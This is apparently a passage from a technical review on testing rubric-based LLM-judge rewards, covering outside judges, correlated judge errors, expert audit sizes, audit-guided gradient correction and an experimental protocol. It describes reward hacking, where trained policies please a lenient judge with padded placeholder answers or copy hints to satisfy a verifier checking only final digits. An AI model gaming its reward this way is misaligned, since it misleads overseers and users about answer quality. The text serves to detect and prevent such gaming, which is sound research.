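A judge swap can't separate the effect of the judge from chance unless several training runs are done with each judge. The HealthBench error bars here cover only the variation from the choice of test prompts. A judge swap also can't reveal a fault that all the judges share.

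### Judges outside the training loop

A judge not used in training can show whether an improvement carries over to other standards. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used two such judges. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. The reward combined a different judge's rubric score with a measure of how well the search worked.

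A separate model then answered each question from the search results, and two judges that had never seen the rubric rated the answers. With three retrieved passages, adding the rubric to the reward raised the average rating from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but both judges' ratings rose at all three rubric weights tested. The share of questions with an answer among the first three passages also rose, from 71.9% to as much as 74.0%.

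Both outside judges saw the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable they would be without it. The judges' ratings differed steadily, with an average standard deviation of about 0.12 between the two, and Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges score independently. But one judge's ratings averaged 0.85 and the other's 0.64, and a constant difference of that size produces a standard deviation of 0.11 by itself. The disagreement is therefore hardly any evidence that the judges make different mistakes.

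An outside judge is more useful if it grades the policy throughout training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a set of hard HealthBench questions. Sonnet costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it would have been too expensive as the training judge.

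Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A single test at the end would not have shown when the policy was best.

If the stronger judge were stricter by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower but have the same shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might instead change as the policy's style changes, so they also compared individual verdicts. At step 600, the training judge counted 41.5% of the medical criteria as met when the stronger judge did not, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Many answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

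As a remedy, the researchers left a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step. Late in training, this raised scores from the stronger judge by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. But almost every result comes from a single run. The researchers repeated only one setting, a smaller model on medical questions. With half the criteria left out, it scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric, so the second run showed no benefit.

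### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong, and three judges each accept every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept 0.8% of the wrong answers, and an answer with three approvals has less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the judges always make the same mistakes, that chance is 17%, the same as with one judge.

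The agreement rate between two judges doesn't show whether they share mistakes. Two judges with identical mistakes agree on every answer, while two with independent mistakes agree on 84%, so the pair with identical mistakes looks more reliable even though it is less useful. Training can also make shared mistakes more common, as it did in Zhou's experiment.

Disagreements between judges can be more revealing. *Judging the Judges* trained a policy on the combined rating of two judges and set the advantage to zero for any answer on which they differed strongly. In a later run with a similar pair of judges, one rubric required an answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's answer argued the opposite, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek's low rating reflected a clear violation of the rubric, but the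 zero advantage prevented the policy from learning from it.

Across four such runs, the filter removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Most of these disagreements probably came from GPT-4o-mini's leniency, not from answers that were hard to judge. A team that uses a filter like this should have an expert read a sample of the answers it removes.

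### How many answers should people check?

An expert audit can estimate what share of the answers a judge accepts are wrong. If that share is e and an expert checks 60 accepted answers at random, the probability of finding no errors is (1 − e)⁶⁰, which equals 0.05 when e is 4.9%. So if the expert finds no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If a larger sample also has no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

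| Answers checked without finding an error | Upper limit on the error rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One error among 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. The calculation also assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert misses a third of them, finding no errors in a sample of 60 only shows that the error rate is below about 7.3%.

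A random sample can miss rare but serious mistakes. If 1% of accepted answers contain dangerous advice, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them. Experts should also read answers that seem likely to be bad, such as ones that judges disagree on, but a team must keep these out of the estimate because they aren't a random sample. Each estimate applies only to the version of the policy that wrote the answers, so a team has to repeat the audit as training continues.

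If the judge rates answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, experts can measure its selection error by comparing pairs of answers to the same question without seeing the judge's ratings. The experts should see the full question and have enough time, because a fluent answer can persuade both people and models.

### Using an audit to correct training

Audits can do more than measure errors. Moya and colleagues use them to change the direction of training, with a method they call projected audit correction. Let g be the direction that raises the average reward fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. The correction is

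u = −λ (h − (h·g / g·g) g)

where λ sets its strength, and the policy moves along g + u instead of g. The minus sign pushes against accepted errors. The subtraction inside the brackets removes the part of h that points along g, so at that moment the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises. If the verifier accepts every right answer, any accepted errors that the correction prevents must then be replaced by right answers.

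The earlier example of three answers shows the effect. The policy gives answer A with probability 0.10, B with 0.70 and C with 0.20, and the verifier accepts A and B. Suppose an audit finds that only A is correct. With λ set to 5, the probabilities start to change at these rates:

| | A, correct | B, accepted error | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | −0.005 | +0.050 | +0.046 |
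| Reward with correction | +0.060 | −0.014 | +0.046 |

The acceptance rate rises equally fast in both cases, but with the correction, A becomes more common instead of B. In this example, B becomes less common only if the correction's strength, λ, is above 3.9. In a simulated task, Moya and colleagues also pushed directly against the errors, without removing the part that points along g. At first, this made right answers rarer too.

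Experts can check a random sample of the accepted answers. If they check each one with probability 1/4 and count every error they find four times, their estimate of h is correct on average. The estimate gets noisier as they check fewer answers.

The researchers tested the method by having Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. With the correction, 97.2% of the final answers were right when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% were right when they audited a quarter of them. In the uncorrected training described earlier, 2.2% were right.

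This is strong evidence that a partial audit can supply the information the reward lacks, but the task was unusually favourable. One common kind of error accounted for the whole problem, and the audit labels were always right. Checking a quarter of accepted answers would also be a lot of work. In a run with 1,024 answers per step, half accepted, experts would have to read 128 answers at every step.

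### Trying the judge on a task with an answer key

A team can also test its method on a similar task that does have an answer key. Before training a model to give medical advice, for example, it could train the same model on medical exam questions, with the same judge and the same way of writing rubrics. The team would hide the key from the judge and use it to check whether answers that earn more reward are more often correct. The people or models that write the rubrics must not see the key either, because the rubrics could then give the judge information that it would lack on the real task.

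*Judging the Judges* includes a comparison of this kind, with separate policies for medicine and science. In medicine, the two-judge method beat the untrained model by 10.7 points on HealthBench, as graded by GPT-4o-mini. In science, it led by 2.3 points on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key. That figure is an average over ten different orders of the answer choices. The method's success was much clearer with a judge as grader than with a key, but the medical gain could still be real, because GPQA questions are very hard for a model of this size.

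For a result to carry over, the two tasks have to be alike in the ways that affect training:

- The model should be wrong about equally often on both, since a judge has more errors to accept when most answers are wrong.
- The judge should be about equally good at telling better answers from worse ones. The key can measure this on the exam questions, and expert comparisons can measure it on the advice.
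- The same shortcuts should be available. An exam question with a one-line answer leaves little room for padding, so success there can't rule out padding in longer advice.

A failure on the task with an answer key is usually more informative than a success. Judges can often work out the answer to an exam question themselves, so they catch wrong answers more easily than bad advice. If the method fails even on exam questions, the team has good reason to doubt it.

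### A worked protocol

No established standard exists for testing a rubric reward. The plan below combines the tests in this section with the control runs described earlier, and its numbers are only reasonable starting points. The plan is written for a team that wants to train a model with about 4 billion parameters to give medical advice.

1. Before training, the team samples 16 answers to each of 200 questions and has the judge score each answer five times. It also swaps questions and deletes key recommendations to see whether the scores respond. Experts compare 100 pairs of answers to measure how often the judge prefers the worse one.
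2. The team names its main comparison, which is between the rubric judge's real scores and the same judge's scores shuffled within each group. It also fixes the number of training steps and the tests in advance.
3. It trains the models in the table below, pairing each run on real scores with a run on shuffled scores that starts from the same seed.
4. Every 20 steps, a judge from another model family grades answers to held-out questions without seeing the rubrics. The team also records the length, format and stated confidence of the answers.
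5. After training, experts compare 100 pairs of answers from the real and shuffled runs and 100 pairs from the real runs and the untrained model, without knowing which is which. They also check 60 random answers that the judge scored highly for serious errors.

| Reward | Runs on the main model | Runs on a model from another family | Runs on exam questions with a hidden key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge | 8 | 4 | 4 |
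| Same judge, shuffled scores | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Same judge without a rubric | 4 | – | – |
| Length and format only | 4 | – | – |
| Same rubrics, different judge | 4 | – | – |

With eight pairs, an exact test can still find a significant difference if one pair shows a small difference in the opposite direction, whereas with six, all the pairs would have to differ in the same direction. The second model should be one that improves under a reward known to be good but hardly at all under random rewards, since a lead over the shuffled runs is easiest to see on such a model.

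The plan needs 44 training runs. In *Judging the Judges*, a run with a model of this size took about an hour on eight H100 processors, so all 44 would take about two days on the same hardware. A team with a much larger model could run the full plan on a smaller model and repeat only the main comparison at full size, though the results might differ.

| Result on the held-out tests | Conclusion it supports |
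|---|---|
| The rubric judge beats all the control rewards, and experts prefer its answers | The information in the rubric scores improved the answers |
| Real and shuffled scores produce the same gain | Training helped, but it didn't matter which answer got which score |
| The rubric judge beats shuffled scores but not the length and format reward | The judge mainly taught length and format |
| The rubric judge beats shuffled scores but not the judge without a rubric | The judge's scores helped, but the rubrics added little |
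| The training judge's score rises while the outside judge or the experts see a decline | The policy learned to please its judge |
| The gain disappears with a different judge | The result depends on the judge as well as the rubrics |
| The method works on exam questions but not on advice | The training set-up works, but the judge or the rubrics aren't good enough for advice |
| No reward produces a gain, even on exam questions | The set-up may be faulty, so the test can't settle whether the rubrics are good |

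The experts' comparisons should count for more than any judge's score, but 100 pairs can detect only a fairly clear preference. If there are no ties, one side has to win at least 61 pairs for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The pairs should also come from all eight seeds, so that one unusually good model doesn't decide the result. If experts prefer the trained model to the untrained one but show no clear preference between the real and shuffled runs, the team has no evidence that its rubrics caused the improvement.
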